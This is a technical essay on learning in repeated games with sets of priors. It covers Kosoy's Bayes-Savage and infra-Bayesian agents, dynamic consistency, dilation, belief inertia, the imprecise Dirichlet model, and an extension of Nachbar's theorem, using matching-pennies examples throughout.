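Kosoy's early proposal for the grain-of-truth problem used minimax regret. It dates from 2016 at the earliest, because it responds to a result that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, announced in June of that year. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes how Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found priors that contain a grain of truth for very rich classes of strategies. Their players can consult a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about other players who have access to the same kind of device. Players who simply maximise their expected payoffs still don't generally converge to a Nash equilibrium in this setting, but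 players who use Thompson sampling do. (They repeatedly draw a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act as if it were true.)

Kosoy regarded this as proof that the problem could be solved, but not as the final solution. The results require all players to share one oracle, and there are many oracles. Choosing one amounts to choosing an equilibrium for every possible game in advance, which leaves out how players might arrive at an equilibrium.

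Kosoy's alternative was a player with incomplete models, the partial models described earlier. The player puts ordinary prior weights on many such models, giving less weight to those that take a longer computer program to write down. Each program may also read a sequence of bits that stand for whatever the model leaves open, and the player assumes nothing about these bits. Kosoy called a player who applies minimax regret to the resulting credal set a Bayes-Savage agent. She hoped that such agents would converge to Nash equilibrium under some assumptions and would at least learn to avoid dominated strategies under weaker ones, but she offered this as a research programme and proved neither result.

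Kosoy rejected plain maxmin because it fails on *bandit problems*, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. Suppose each of two machines pays 1 with some fixed probability between 0 and 1. The credal set includes the case in which neither machine ever pays. Every strategy therefore has a lower expectation of 0, so the maxmin rule ranks them all equally, even one that abandons a machine after it has paid out a hundred times in a row. Minimax regret penalizes that strategy, because it would do far worse than the best available if the abandoned machine pays 90 percent of the time and the other never does. To keep her regret low, a player has to try both machines and then favour the better one. Kosoy compared this behaviour to that of UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the machine with the highest payout rate still plausible on the evidence.

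Later infra-Bayesian work returned to maxmin and avoided the problem in a different way. The agent has several hypotheses, each of them a credal set, and an ordinary prior that gives them weights ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on. She takes the worst case within each hypothesis separately and maximises the weighted average:

ζ₁ × [ min over μ in C₁ of U(σ, μ) ] + ζ₂ × [ min over μ in C₂ of U(σ, μ) ] + …

Suppose she gives half her weight to "machine A pays at least 80 percent of the time, and B does anything" and half to the same statement with A and B swapped. If she always plays A, her worst case is 0.8 a round under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, averaging 0.4. If she is patient, she can raise her worst case to nearly 0.8 under either hypothesis by trying both machines occasionally and otherwise playing the one with the better record. She now has a reason to learn, because the worst case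 under one hypothesis can't cancel her gains under another.

The weighted sum equals the lowest expected payoff over a single credal set, whose members are all the mixtures ζ₁μ₁ + ζ₂μ₂ + … with one μ taken from each hypothesis. Maximising it is therefore a maxmin problem, and an infra-Bayesian agent's best strategy is also a best response to some least favourable prior. This argument applies when each hypothesis is a fixed set of beliefs about the opponent's strategy, but not to the infra-Bayesian hypotheses that describe opponents who react to the agent's policy itself.

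### When a later choice contradicts the plan

A player with one belief who updates by Bayes' rule never wants to change her plan, but a player with a credal set may want to. One of Grünwald and Halpern's examples translates directly into two rounds of matching pennies. The matcher is sure that the mismatcher's overall probability of heads in round two is 2/3, but she has no idea how his second choice depends on his first. Before the game, her maxmin plan for round two is to show heads whatever happens in round one, which guarantees her an expected payoff of 1/3.

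Then she sees his first choice and updates every member of her set by Bayes' rule. Whichever side he showed, some members now make heads certain in round two and others make tails certain. Her probability of heads in that round has widened from a single point to the whole interval from 0 to 1, which statisticians call *dilation*. Her maxmin choice is now to toss a fair coin, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0. She knew before the game that she would abandon her plan whatever she saw.

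Grünwald and Halpern trace the conflict to two games against an imaginary adversary. In the first, he picks a member of the set before round one and has to keep it. If he makes tails certain after one of the mismatcher's first choices, he has to make heads likely after the other. In the second game, he picks a member after seeing the first choice, so he no longer faces that tradeoff. The original plan is optimal in the first game, and the coin is optimal in the second. If the player has a single belief, the adversary has nothing to pick, and the two games are the same.

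One way to avoid the conflict is to use only *rectangular* sets. As Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, define them, these are sets in which one can combine the next-round forecast of any member with the later forecasts of any others, choosing a different member after each outcome, and always get another member. The player can then work backwards from the end of the game. If V′ is the value of the position after the next round, the value now is

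V = min over next-round forecasts m of [ average under m of (payoff this round + δV′) ].

Epstein and Schneider prove that a maxmin player's preferences before and after new information are consistent exactly when her set of priors is rectangular and she updates each prior by Bayes' rule. Their result assumes that every prior gives positive probability to every history. Grünwald and Halpern show that without this assumption, the choices she makes by re-optimising are still optimal under her initial preferences, but some plans that were optimal at the start are no longer optimal under her later preferences.

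Any set can be made rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but this can discard information the player had. In the two-round example, the smallest rectangular set that contains the matcher's beliefs is the vacuous set. Using it makes her consistent, but she loses the information that heads had a probability of 2/3, and she tosses a coin from the start. Likewise, if she thinks the mismatcher plays like a coin with a fixed bias between 0.6 and 0.8, the smallest rectangular set containing her beliefs also includes opponents who change their bias within those limits every round.

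Epstein and Schneider acknowledge the drawback with a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone whose probability for blue runs from 1/6 to 1/2 prefers a bet on "blue or green", which wins with probability 2/3, to a bet on "red or green", whose probability of winning could be as low as 1/2. If she then learns that the drawn ball isn't green, she wants to switch to the second bet, because the lowest probabilities become 1/3 for blue and 2/5 for red. If the ball is green, both bets win. The rectangular enlargement removes the conflict, but it also reverses her initial preference for "blue or green", a preference most people find natural. Epstein and Schneider reply that many economic applications start from beliefs about the next step, so the set is rectangular from the beginning. They also distinguish the probability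 laws a person considers possible from the larger set she uses for planning. The enlargement doesn't change the range of her next-round forecasts after each history.

Kosoy's Bayes-Savage agents avoid the conflict by choosing a whole policy at the start and following it. Bade (2016), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, identifies a drawback of this approach. If players follow through on every plan that was optimal at the start, their behaviour is indistinguishable from that of Bayesians. This fits the result above, since a maxmin-optimal policy is always a best response to some single prior.

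Infra-Bayesian agents can instead update as they go, using a rule that keeps track of what didn't happen. For each member, the agent records the probability λ that it gave to the observed history, and the payoff b that it led her to expect from all the other histories under her plan. She then maximises

min over members of [ λ × (expected payoff from here on) + b ].

λ and b affect the player's decision when she has a set of beliefs, because they differ between members of the set. With a single belief, they are the same for every choice she might make, so they don't affect the decision and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

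Suppose the matcher has seen heads in round one of the two-round example. One member gave heads probability 1/3 in round one and predicted that round two would show the opposite side to round one. It now makes tails certain, which is why simple updating leads her to abandon heads. But for this member λ is 1/3 and b is 2/3, because it predicted a sure win for her in the history that didn't occur. Showing heads therefore scores −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3. Another member gave heads probability 2/3 in round one and predicted the same side in round two. For that member, heads scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, but a fair coin scores only 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Heads scores 1/3 under all members, so the matcher sticks to her plan.

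Many economists hold that outcomes that can no longer happen shouldn't affect a decision, a principle they call *consequentialism*. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) note that people who dislike unknown probabilities generally have to give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency, which means sticking to their plans. In their experiment with a version of Ellsberg's urn, most such people violated at least one of the two, and they were more likely to keep consequentialism. If that is typical, the infra-Bayesian update describes human behaviour poorly, though this doesn't count against it as a design for an agent. Hill (2020) argues that the conflict arises only because economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better definition removes it.

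### When tossing a coin helps

A maxmin player with the vacuous set values tossing a fair coin at 0 and choosing either side at −1. But once the coin lands on heads, she has to show heads, and she might feel no better off than if she had chosen heads herself. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that anyone troubled by unknown probabilities could get rid of them by tossing a coin. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, answers that this depends on when the randomising takes place. If she tosses the coin before the uncertainty resolves, it evens out her expected payoffs as seen before the toss, but she still faces unknown odds after it lands.

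Saito's model gives the first point of view a weight w and the second a weight 1 − w. The value of a randomised choice is then

w × (worst case of the average) + (1 − w) × (average of the worst cases).

For the matcher's fair coin, the value is w × 0 + (1 − w) × (−1) = w − 1. If w is 1, the coin is worth 0 and removes the problem entirely, and if w is 0, it is worth −1, the same as heads or tails alone. According to Saito, game theorists have used both extremes, and each gives implausible predictions in some games. In an experiment he cites, people who disliked unknown odds varied widely in whether they valued a coin toss beforehand.

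In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020), whether hedging works depends on when nature settles the unknown probabilities. Hedging works if the imaginary adversary has to choose q before he sees the matcher's coin, but if he can wait until it lands, he makes her lose every time. The first assumption fits matching pennies better, because the real mismatcher moves when she does and can't see her private coin toss.

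The matcher must also be willing to follow the coin after it lands. Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015) show that dynamic consistency makes people indifferent to this kind of randomising in advance. A player who commits to a policy avoids this problem because the coin is part of the policy. The infra-Bayesian update gives the same result if the agent treats the coin's other side as a history that didn't happen. After the coin lands on heads, showing heads scores ½(2q − 1) − ½(2q − 1) = 0 for every q, but switching to tails scores −(2q − 1), which is −1 in the worst case.

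The least-favourable-prior result also depends on whether a player can hedge by randomizing. Suppose the matcher can sit out a round for a payoff of −0.1, and her set is vacuous. If tossing a coin doesn't protect her, sitting out is the maxmin choice, since heads and tails could each give her −1. Yet sitting out isn't a best response to any prior in the set, because the better of heads and tails earns at least 0 on average whatever q is. If the coin does protect her, it guarantees her 0 on average, so she has no reason to sit out.

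## What it means for a set of priors to learn

A player with one prior has learned to predict her opponent once her forecasts stay close to his true probabilities. A player with a credal set has a range of forecasts after each history, so "learning" could mean several things. It could mean *coverage*, where the range contains his true probability, or *convergence of every member*, where the whole range closes in on that probability. If she has only a partial model of him, she might require only that her forecasts come to respect some true regularity in his play, whatever they are in rounds the regularity leaves open.

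The vacuous set has coverage and nothing else, since it can never be wrong but also never narrows.

Every member's forecast can converge to the true probability without coverage. Suppose the set's only member is the matcher's belief from fictitious play, and the mismatcher shows heads with probability 1/√2, about 0.707. After k heads in n rounds, the matcher's forecast is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This converges to 1/√2 but never equals it, because 1/√2 is irrational, so the set never contains the true probability.

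For the remaining case, *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses a sequence of observations that come in pairs, where the second always repeats the first. Suppose the mismatcher plays this way and starts each pair with whichever side the matcher considers less likely. She can become nearly certain of the repetitions, yet her forecast for the first round of every pair is off by at least 1/2. She has learned a true partial model without coverage or convergence to the truth. That model still raises the payoff she can guarantee. If she tosses a coin in the first round of each pair and copies his last choice in the second, she wins 1/2 a round on average, while the vacuous set guarantees her only 0.

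A player whose whole range converges to the truth also learns all true partial models, because the true probabilities satisfy those models. No other implication holds among the three definitions of learning.

### Updating each member separately

The usual way to revise a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member. Vallinder calls this imprecise conditionalization in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. If a member gave probability zero to an event that then happens, one option is to drop that member from the set.

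This works well if the set has finitely many corners and each corner contains a grain of truth. The argument is a small extension of the earlier one for a single prior, not a published theorem. Suppose the matcher's set consists of all mixtures of K beliefs, each of which gives the mismatcher's true strategy a weight of at least λ. Each of these K beliefs misses by η or more in at most ln(1/λ)/(2η²) rounds on average. The forecast of a mixture is always a weighted average of the K forecasts, with weights that change as play goes on, so a mixture can miss by η only if at least one of the K beliefs does. The expected number of rounds in which any member of the set misses by η or more is therefore at most

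K × ln(1/λ) / (2η²).

With three corners, a weight of one in a thousand and misses of at least 0.1, that is about 1,036 rounds. In a related result, Schervish and Seidenfeld proved in 1990 that the members of certain sets with finitely many corners come to agree uniformly.

The sets of priors proposed to express ignorance usually have infinitely many corners, so λ can be arbitrarily small or zero. In those sets, updating each prior separately can fail in two ways.

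### Dilation

The earlier two-round example was a case of dilation, in which an observation widens a player's range of forecasts. Seidenfeld and Wasserman established the basic results on dilation in 1993.

Dilation also occurs in ordinary learning about a coin. Vallinder discusses an example by the philosopher James Joyce in which someone draws a coin from an urn. For every coin in the urn that lands heads with probability α, there is another that lands heads with probability 1 − α, but nothing else is known about the mix. By symmetry, the probability of heads on the first toss is exactly 1/2 under every member of the set. Now suppose the first toss lands heads. If v is the variance of the biases under some member, then the probability of a second head under that member is

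(1/4 + v) / (1/2) = 1/2 + 2v.

The variance is 0 if all the coins are fair and 1/4 if half have two heads and half have two tails. Seeing a head therefore widens the forecast from 1/2 to the range from 1/2 to 1, while a tail would have widened it to the range from 0 to 1/2.

Dilation requires that a player's beliefs allow for some dependence between what she observes and what she is forecasting. The beliefs of a player who is unsure how her opponent reacts to past play do allow for it. Suppose the mismatcher tosses a fair coin in the first round of each pair of rounds and then repeats the result with some probability r. Before the pair begins, the matcher's forecast of heads in the second round is 1/2, whatever r is. After she sees heads in the first round, her forecast is r.

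If r is the same in every pair, she can estimate it from earlier pairs, so her forecast widens less and less as the game goes on. If r can change freely, she is right not to trust any particular value of it, but the observation in each pair widens her forecast from 1/2 to the full range, however long the game lasts. More data don't always remove dilation in statistical models either. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that it appears asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models, which use sets of priors to check how far a conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

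### Belief inertia

In Joyce's example, further tosses don't narrow the range of forecasts much. Under some priors in the set, every coin in the urn has a bias of either 0.51 or 0.49, and under others, every coin has a bias of either 0.99 or 0.01. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the first kind of prior gives heads a probability of about 0.51 on the next toss, and the second about 0.99. She has learned which side the coin favours, but her forecasts still run from 1/2 to 1, and would after a million tosses.

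Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. It is easiest to see with *Beta priors*, a standard family of distributions over the bias of a coin. Each has two positive parameters, a and b, which act like a heads and b tails observed before the game. After n heads in N rounds, its forecast is

(n + a) / (N + a + b).

Suppose the matcher's set contains every Beta prior, including the uniform prior (a = b = 1), and the mismatcher has shown heads in all of the first 1,000 rounds. The prior with a = 1 and b = 1,000,000 still gives heads a probability of about 0.001 in the next round. Because a and b can be arbitrarily large, the priors in the set give forecasts arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 after any finite record.

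Yet every Beta prior learns. If the mismatcher really does play like a coin with a fixed bias, each forecast converges to that bias, because a and b are fixed while N grows. But there is no round by which all the forecasts are close to it. Convergence of every member is therefore useful only if it is uniform, meaning that all the forecasts get close by the same round. Making the set closed doesn't help, because a closed set that contains all the Beta priors also contains every belief that is certain of a single bias, such as 0.3, and these beliefs never change.

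How much this matters depends on why the player has a set. Joyce holds that a rational person shouldn't be more definite than her evidence, so her set should contain every probability function compatible with it. He accepts that some beliefs then never move. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects that spreading one's probability over the whole interval from 0 to 1 makes inductive learning impossible in certain cases. Vallinder argues that the problem is far more general. Before a person has any evidence, almost no probability function is ruled out, so on Joyce's view inertia affects almost all of her beliefs from the start. To avoid this, she has to leave some functions out for reasons that don't come from her evidence. Her choice of set then becomes largely subjective, and she loses much of her advantage over someone who picks a single prior.

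Others are more optimistic about inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs doesn't suffer from it, and Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes to solve the problem with constraints on the set as a whole. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, raises a further problem. If inertia is possible, what a person believes can depend on whether she became aware of a possibility before or after she got evidence.

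Vallinder's point seems hard for a player in a repeated game to avoid. If she wants her range of predictions to narrow, she has to exclude the priors that change least in response to evidence, and she can't work out the cutoff from what she has observed. This doesn't seem too serious a drawback, since a player with a single prior excludes far more.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Peter Walley drew such a line in 1996 with the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. For a coin, it keeps only the Beta priors whose parameters add up to a fixed number s, so that a = st and b = s(1 − t) with t anywhere between 0 and 1. After n heads in N rounds, a member's forecast is (n + st)/(N + s), and as t varies the forecasts cover the interval from

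n / (N + s)  to  (n + s) / (N + s).

Before any data, the probabilities that the set gives to heads span the whole range from 0 to 1. Each prior in the set counts as s rounds of imaginary data, so real data outweigh all the priors at the same rate. With s = 2 and 6 heads in 10 rounds, the range runs from 0.50 to 0.67. After N rounds its width is s/(N + s) whatever the results, so with s = 2 it falls to about 0.02 after 100 rounds. A larger s makes the player more cautious for longer.

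The model also works with more than two outcomes. Bernard (2006) introduces it in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* with Walley's example of a bag of marbles, where six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8, however many colours one thought of in advance. A single prior that treats all colours alike gives 2/9 if it allows for three colours and 1/8 if it allows for ten.

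The interval does not reliably contain the true probability, though. It measures how much the forecast depends on the choice of prior within the family, and leaves out the sampling error that all members share. That error shrinks like 1/√N, much more slowly than the interval's width, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the true probability even though every member's forecast converges to it. If the mismatcher is a coin with a bias of 0.7 and s is 2, a direct calculation gives a chance of about 50 percent that the interval contains 0.7 after 10 rounds, 17 percent after 100 and under 2 percent after 10,000.

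A narrow interval doesn't mean the forecast is accurate either, because every prior in the set models the opponent as a coin. If the mismatcher alternates between heads and tails, the interval narrows toward 1/2, while the true probability of heads is always 0 or 1. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a forum post on the motivation for infra-Bayesianism, describes a worse case for the uniform prior. The source produces only one outcome for a while and then switches, and each stretch is longer than the last. When a stretch ends, the forecast gives a high probability to the outcome that has just stopped, and it stays wrong for longer every time. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 contains the uniform prior, and its forecasts soon differ very little from that prior's, so it fails in the same way.

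### The model in games

*Learning in games using the imprecise Dirichlet model* (Quaeghebeur and de Cooman, 2009) applies this model to fictitious play. The players still assume that the opponent uses a fixed mixed strategy and still care only about the current round. But each player starts with the full range of forecasts and may choose any E-admissible action (a best response to some member of her current set). In a game of pure conflict such as matching pennies, she may use the maxmin rule to narrow down these actions.

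One objection to a single prior is that it doesn't show how much a player knows. If her forecast after a thousand rounds happens to equal her initial guess, she acts exactly as she did at the start. With a set of priors, she has many permissible choices at first and usually fewer as evidence comes in.

They then ask which of Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps's results on fictitious play still hold. One concerns *strict equilibria*, in which each player's action is her only best response to the other's. Players with single priors who once play a strict equilibrium play it forever, but players with sets of priors may not. Quaeghebeur and de Cooman give an example in which the players reach a strict equilibrium in one round and leave it in the next, because other actions were still permissible. They show that the result holds under the stronger condition that the equilibrium actions are the only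 permissible ones. After each round, each player's new set of forecasts is a weighted average of her old set and the action she has just seen. Her equilibrium action is the unique best response to both, so it remains her only permissible action.

Two more results still hold in full. If the players use the same pair of actions in every round from some date on, that pair is an equilibrium. If the frequencies of their actions converge, they converge to an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Neither result guarantees that play converges, and convergent frequencies don't mean accurate forecasts, as the example of the cycling players showed earlier.

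Sets of priors can help with one failure of fictitious play. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to go out together but prefer different places. Quaeghebeur and de Cooman show that with certain single priors they miss each other every evening, even though the frequencies of their choices converge to the mixed equilibrium. With sets of priors, each player often has more than one permissible choice, and if they pick among these arbitrarily, they will very likely break the pattern eventually.

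In matching pennies the benefit is short-lived, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the matcher uses the maxmin rule with s = 2. She strictly prefers to toss a fair coin only while 1/2 lies strictly inside her interval, which means that

n / (N + 2) < 1/2 < (n + 2) / (N + 2).

This holds exactly when the numbers of heads and tails she has seen differ by less than two. Once heads are ahead by three, she shows heads every time, just as she would with a uniform prior. If the mismatcher follows the same rule, both players soon stop randomising except for short periods when the lead changes, and the long cycles of fictitious play can start again. Their sets have narrowed as they would if the players had learned, but each player is still wrong about what kind of opponent the other is.

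### What a single prior can learn

Richer models than the coin could fix that particular mistake, but no prior can learn to predict every strategy. In *Merging with a set of probability measures*, Noguchi (2015) characterises exactly which sets of strategies some prior can learn to predict.

Noguchi uses *conditioning rules*, which sort all possible histories into finitely many classes. For example, one rule sorts histories by the opponent's last action. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability 1/3 after heads and 2/3 after tails, this rule captures his strategy completely, because his probabilities are the same for all histories in a class. A family of rules *generates* a strategy if, for every ε > 0, some rule in the family has classes within which the strategy's probabilities differ by at most ε. It *eventually* generates the strategy if this holds, with probability one, from some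 date on. Noguchi proves that one prior can learn a set of strategies exactly when some countable family of conditioning rules eventually generates all of them. His main theorem requires accurate forecasts at every date from some point on, and he also proves a matching version that allows exceptions on a vanishing share of dates.

One direction has a short proof. For any prior, we can sort histories by its forecast, rounded to the nearest tenth, then to the nearest hundredth, and so on. Each rounding is a rule that sorts histories into finitely many classes, and there are countably many of these rules. If the player learns to predict some strategy, her forecasts eventually get close to its true probabilities. Two late histories with nearly the same forecast must then have nearly the same true probabilities, so these rules eventually generate the strategy.

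For the other direction, Noguchi builds a suitable prior. The player begins with a coarse rule and forecasts each class using the frequencies she has observed in it. She switches to a finer rule only when she has enough observations in a class that a badly misleading frequency is very unlikely.

With such a prior, a player can learn to predict a coin of any bias, any strategy that depends on the last k rounds for any k, and any strategy a finite automaton can carry out. She can also learn to predict any strategy whose conditioning rules a computer program can calculate, which includes most strategies anyone would use in practice. In a game, what she can learn also depends on her own actions. Noguchi gives the example of opponents who toss a fair coin if she plays a certain action for the first n rounds and may do anything otherwise. She can learn to predict all of them if she plays that action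 for n rounds, but not if she stops earlier.

The result doesn't get around Nachbar's theorem. Noguchi shows that if both players' sets consist of the strategies generated by the same countable family, the sets are learnable and diverse in Nachbar's sense, so they can't also contain approximate best responses for both players. But players with single priors may still do well. In *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, a working paper marked as very preliminary, Noguchi (2006) constructs priors with which players almost surely reach an approximate equilibrium in any repeated game, as long as they optimise only approximately and always randomise a little. Each player learns to predict the other when both play their actual strategies. Nachbar's condition is stronger because it requires that each player could also have predicted the other while playing any other strategy in her own set.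 A theory of credal sets has to improve on players like these as well as on naive fictitious play.

A set of strategies that one prior can learn is different from a set that a player holds as her belief. The set of all coins is learnable because the uniform prior over biases learns every one of them. If a player holds the same coins as a credal set, the set also contains their mixtures, and therefore every distribution over biases. This set has complete inertia, so she learns nothing about any coin except in extreme cases.

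Conversely, a player can hold a set that no prior could learn, such as the earlier partial model of a mismatcher who never shows the same side three times in a row. This constraint leaves him free to choose in at least about half of all rounds, and in those he can play whichever side she forecasts as less likely. No single prior can therefore learn to predict every strategy that obeys the constraint, though a forecaster can learn the constraint itself.

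### Kosoy's forecasting theorem

Kosoy's paper gives a general result of this kind. A forecaster watches an endless sequence of observations and, after each one, announces a single probability distribution over the entire future. She has a countable list of incomplete models, each a convex set of distributions over sequences. For each model and history, she also has a closed convex set of distributions that the model still allows, which must contain what every member of the model predicts after that history. If there are finitely many possible observations, she can construct this set by updating each member by Bayes' rule and adding the boundary.

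Kosoy proves that there is a forecaster whose forecast approaches every model on the list that contains the true distribution. With probability one, the distance between her forecast and the set of distributions that each such model still allows goes to zero. Her forecast doesn't have to approach the true distribution itself.

The proof treats the forecast as the prices in a betting market. For each model, some gamblers make bets that are profitable if the model is true. In the example with pairs, suppose the price of "the second observation will repeat the first" is 0.8. A gambler who trusts the model buys the bet for 0.8 and collects 1, a profit of 0.2. By a fixed-point theorem, the forecaster can always choose prices at which the gamblers together make no profit, so no single gambler can win more than a limited amount. If the price kept falling short of 1 by at least 0.1, this gambler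 could win an unlimited amount, so the price has to approach 1. The same argument works for any other model on the list, because whenever the forecast lies outside the model's convex set, some bet is profitable if that model is true.

The guarantee holds even if the true distribution is adversarial and depends on the forecasts. It covers the mismatcher who pairs his choices and starts each pair with the side the forecaster considers less likely, and the forecaster still learns about the pairs. Models can also constrain probabilities without fixing them. In one of Kosoy's examples, the model requires only that each of three possible observations has a probability of at least 0.1, as it would if a noisy sensor sometimes reported a random result.

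Kosoy compares the theorem to the merging of opinions in Bayesian learning but notes that it is weaker. When a Bayesian's beliefs merge with the truth, they become accurate for all future events at once, including events that depend on the infinite future. Kosoy instead uses the *Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance*, which compares the expected values that two distributions give to functions that don't vary too sharply. She has to rescale it at every step, because otherwise the shared past would soon make any two forecasts look close. In her main example, the rescaled distance gives each round half as much weight as the one before it, so distant rounds hardly count.

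Two coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.501 show the difference. Their predictions for the next ten rounds are almost the same, and the rescaled distance between them is tiny. But the event "heads comes up in more than 50.05 percent of rounds in the long run" has probability 0 for the first coin and 1 for the second, so by the standard that merging requires, they are as far apart as possible. Noguchi notes that no prior can merge in the strong sense even with all coins, but that accurate forecasts of the near future are enough for convergence to equilibrium when players discount the future.

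The theorem is also weaker in that it gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy sets aside how much computation the forecaster would need.

A further limit on sets of priors is that a single prior can always match the next-round forecasts of Kosoy's forecaster. This forecaster announces one distribution after each history. By the same equivalence between forecasting rules and strategies as before, her next-round forecasts together define such a prior, though its longer-range forecasts may differ from hers. A Bayesian with this prior therefore predicts the next round just as well, and an opponent can fool both in the rounds that the true models leave open. The incomplete models are useful because they lead to this forecaster, and it is hard to see how anyone would find the equivalent prior by listing complete strategies.

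The forecaster also has no actions or payoffs, so although the sequence may depend on her forecasts, no opponent reacts to what she does. Even if the observations included both players' actions, the guarantee would cover only histories that occur. Suppose the mismatcher always shows heads right after the matcher shows tails. The matcher could then win every even round by showing tails in odd rounds and heads in even ones. But if she never shows tails, her forecasts can converge to every true model on her list without her learning what would happen if she did. And if she played a best response to the forecast, she would be relying on its probabilities for the open rounds, where the theorem gives her no reason to trust them.

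## Whether Nachbar's theorem carries over to sets of priors

Nachbar's theorem assumes that each player has one belief, whereas a player with a credal set has many. But if she follows the maxmin rule, her plan is a best response to one belief in her set, the least favourable prior. If starting from that prior would let her learn everything the theorem requires, the theorem applies to it, and her plan again falls outside the strategies her opponent considers possible.

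The extension below combines Nachbar's theorem with the minimax argument. Neither the extension nor the constructed examples that test it have been published. The closest published result concerns single decisions. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that someone who follows Wald's approach to statistics, which includes a version of the maxmin rule, always chooses as if she had a single prior, even if her preferences don't fit one. Nachbar (2001), in *Bayesian learning in repeated games of incomplete information*, extended his impossibility result in another direction, to players whose payoffs are private.

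### From many beliefs to one

Let C₁ be the matcher's credal set and C₂ the mismatcher's, both closed and convex. As before, A contains the strategies he considers possible for her, and B those she considers possible for him. Suppose A and B are diverse in Nachbar's sense. Suppose also that with any single belief in C₁, she would learn to predict any strategy in B while playing any strategy in A, and likewise for him with C₂. Lastly, suppose both players care at least a little about the future, and each picks a maxmin-optimal plan before round one and keeps to it.

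1. Let σ* be any maxmin-optimal plan of the matcher. It is a best response to her least favourable prior μ*, which belongs to C₁.
2. It is still a best response to μ* after every history that μ* considers reachable. Otherwise she could improve the plan at that point and raise her expected payoff from the start.
3. The same reasoning gives the mismatcher a plan τ* and a least favourable prior ν* in C₂.
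4. Since μ* and ν* belong to the two credal sets, they can learn everything that Nachbar's theorem requires. They are an ordinary pair of single priors, and A and B are learnable and diverse for them.
5. By Nachbar's theorem, A contains no best response to μ*, and B contains none to ν*. So σ* is not in A, and τ* is not in B.

This result covers the same games as the original theorem. It holds at any positive discount factor if M is below m for both players, and at small positive discount factors in all games without weakly dominant actions.

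The other choice rules fare no better, because E-admissible plans and minimax-regret plans are also best responses to some member of the set.

Very large sets satisfy the assumption that every belief learns. Let A and B each contain the three strategies from Nachbar's small example: a fair coin, always heads and always tails. Let β be the belief that gives each of them a probability of one third, and let the matcher's set contain every belief of the form

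½β + ½κ,

where κ can be any belief at all. An infra-Bayesian agent has this set if she gives half her weight to the precise hypothesis β and half to the vacuous set. Every member gives each of the three strategies a weight of at least 1/6. By the earlier bound for beliefs with a grain of truth, it misses by 0.1 or more in at most about 90 rounds on average.

With δ = 0.9, none of the three strategies is maxmin-optimal for her. The coin guarantees 0 and always heads guarantees −5. She can do better by tossing a coin in round one, repeating the mismatcher's first choice until he departs from it, and then tossing a coin forever. If β is right, this plan earns her an expected 6. Under the worst κ, he departs from his first choice in round two and she loses 0.9. The plan therefore guarantees ½ × 6 − ½ × 0.9 = 2.55, but it isn't one of the strategies that the mismatcher considers possible.

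The same holds for longer lists. If an infra-Bayesian agent gives every strategy on a list its own precise hypothesis, every belief in her combined set has a grain of truth for each strategy on the list. Her partial models then don't let her escape Nachbar's theorem, however much weight she gives them.

### Testing the premises

The minimax argument needs closed sets, and closing a set can add beliefs under which a player never learns. Suppose the matcher assigns probability w to the mismatcher always showing the same side, with heads and tails equally likely, and the remaining probability to him tossing a fair coin. Her set contains every such belief with 0 < w ≤ 1/2. Under each one she can learn all three strategies, and copying the mismatcher's first choice is worth 9w when δ is 0.9. But w can be arbitrarily small, so no plan guarantees more than 0. Tossing a coin guarantees 0, so it is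 maxmin-optimal, and it belongs to A. Closing the set adds the least favourable prior, the belief with w = 0, under which she is certain of a fair coin and never learns anything else.

Learning concerns the long run, but the minimax argument uses a notion of closeness that compares only the probabilities of finite histories. Noguchi points out that this notion doesn't capture differences in long-run behaviour. Leaving the set open doesn't help, because the lowest expected payoff of any plan is the same over a set and its closure, so both lead to the same choices. The axioms in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* yield a closed convex set, which is unique for a given person's preferences except in a degenerate case. The extension therefore requires that a player would learn when starting from any belief in the closed set.

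Exact optimality is a further assumption. A plan within ε of the maxmin value is also within ε of a best response to the least favourable prior, but only when payoffs are evaluated from round one, where losses in distant rounds have little weight. A player with a credal set must therefore meet something like Nachbar's requirement that her plan be nearly optimal after every history she thinks she can reach.

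The proof holds even if the least favourable prior gives some histories probability zero, because learning in Nachbar's sense requires giving positive probability to every history that can occur. But this requirement covers only strategies in A and B, and the theorem concludes that the players' actual plans lie outside them. When two such players meet, they may produce a history to which the least favourable prior gave probability zero. After that, being a best response to that prior no longer restricts what a player does.

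The assumption that players keep to their plans matters more. Nachbar's theorem covers myopic players, but a myopic player has no plan to keep to, so she chooses again each round. Suppose she holds the large set described above, updates every belief in it by Bayes' rule, and has seen a long run of heads. One of her beliefs put half its weight on exactly this run followed by a tail, so it now gives tails a probability of about 0.75. If another head comes up, a different belief, which put the same weight on the run ending one round later, gives tails a similar probability for the next round.

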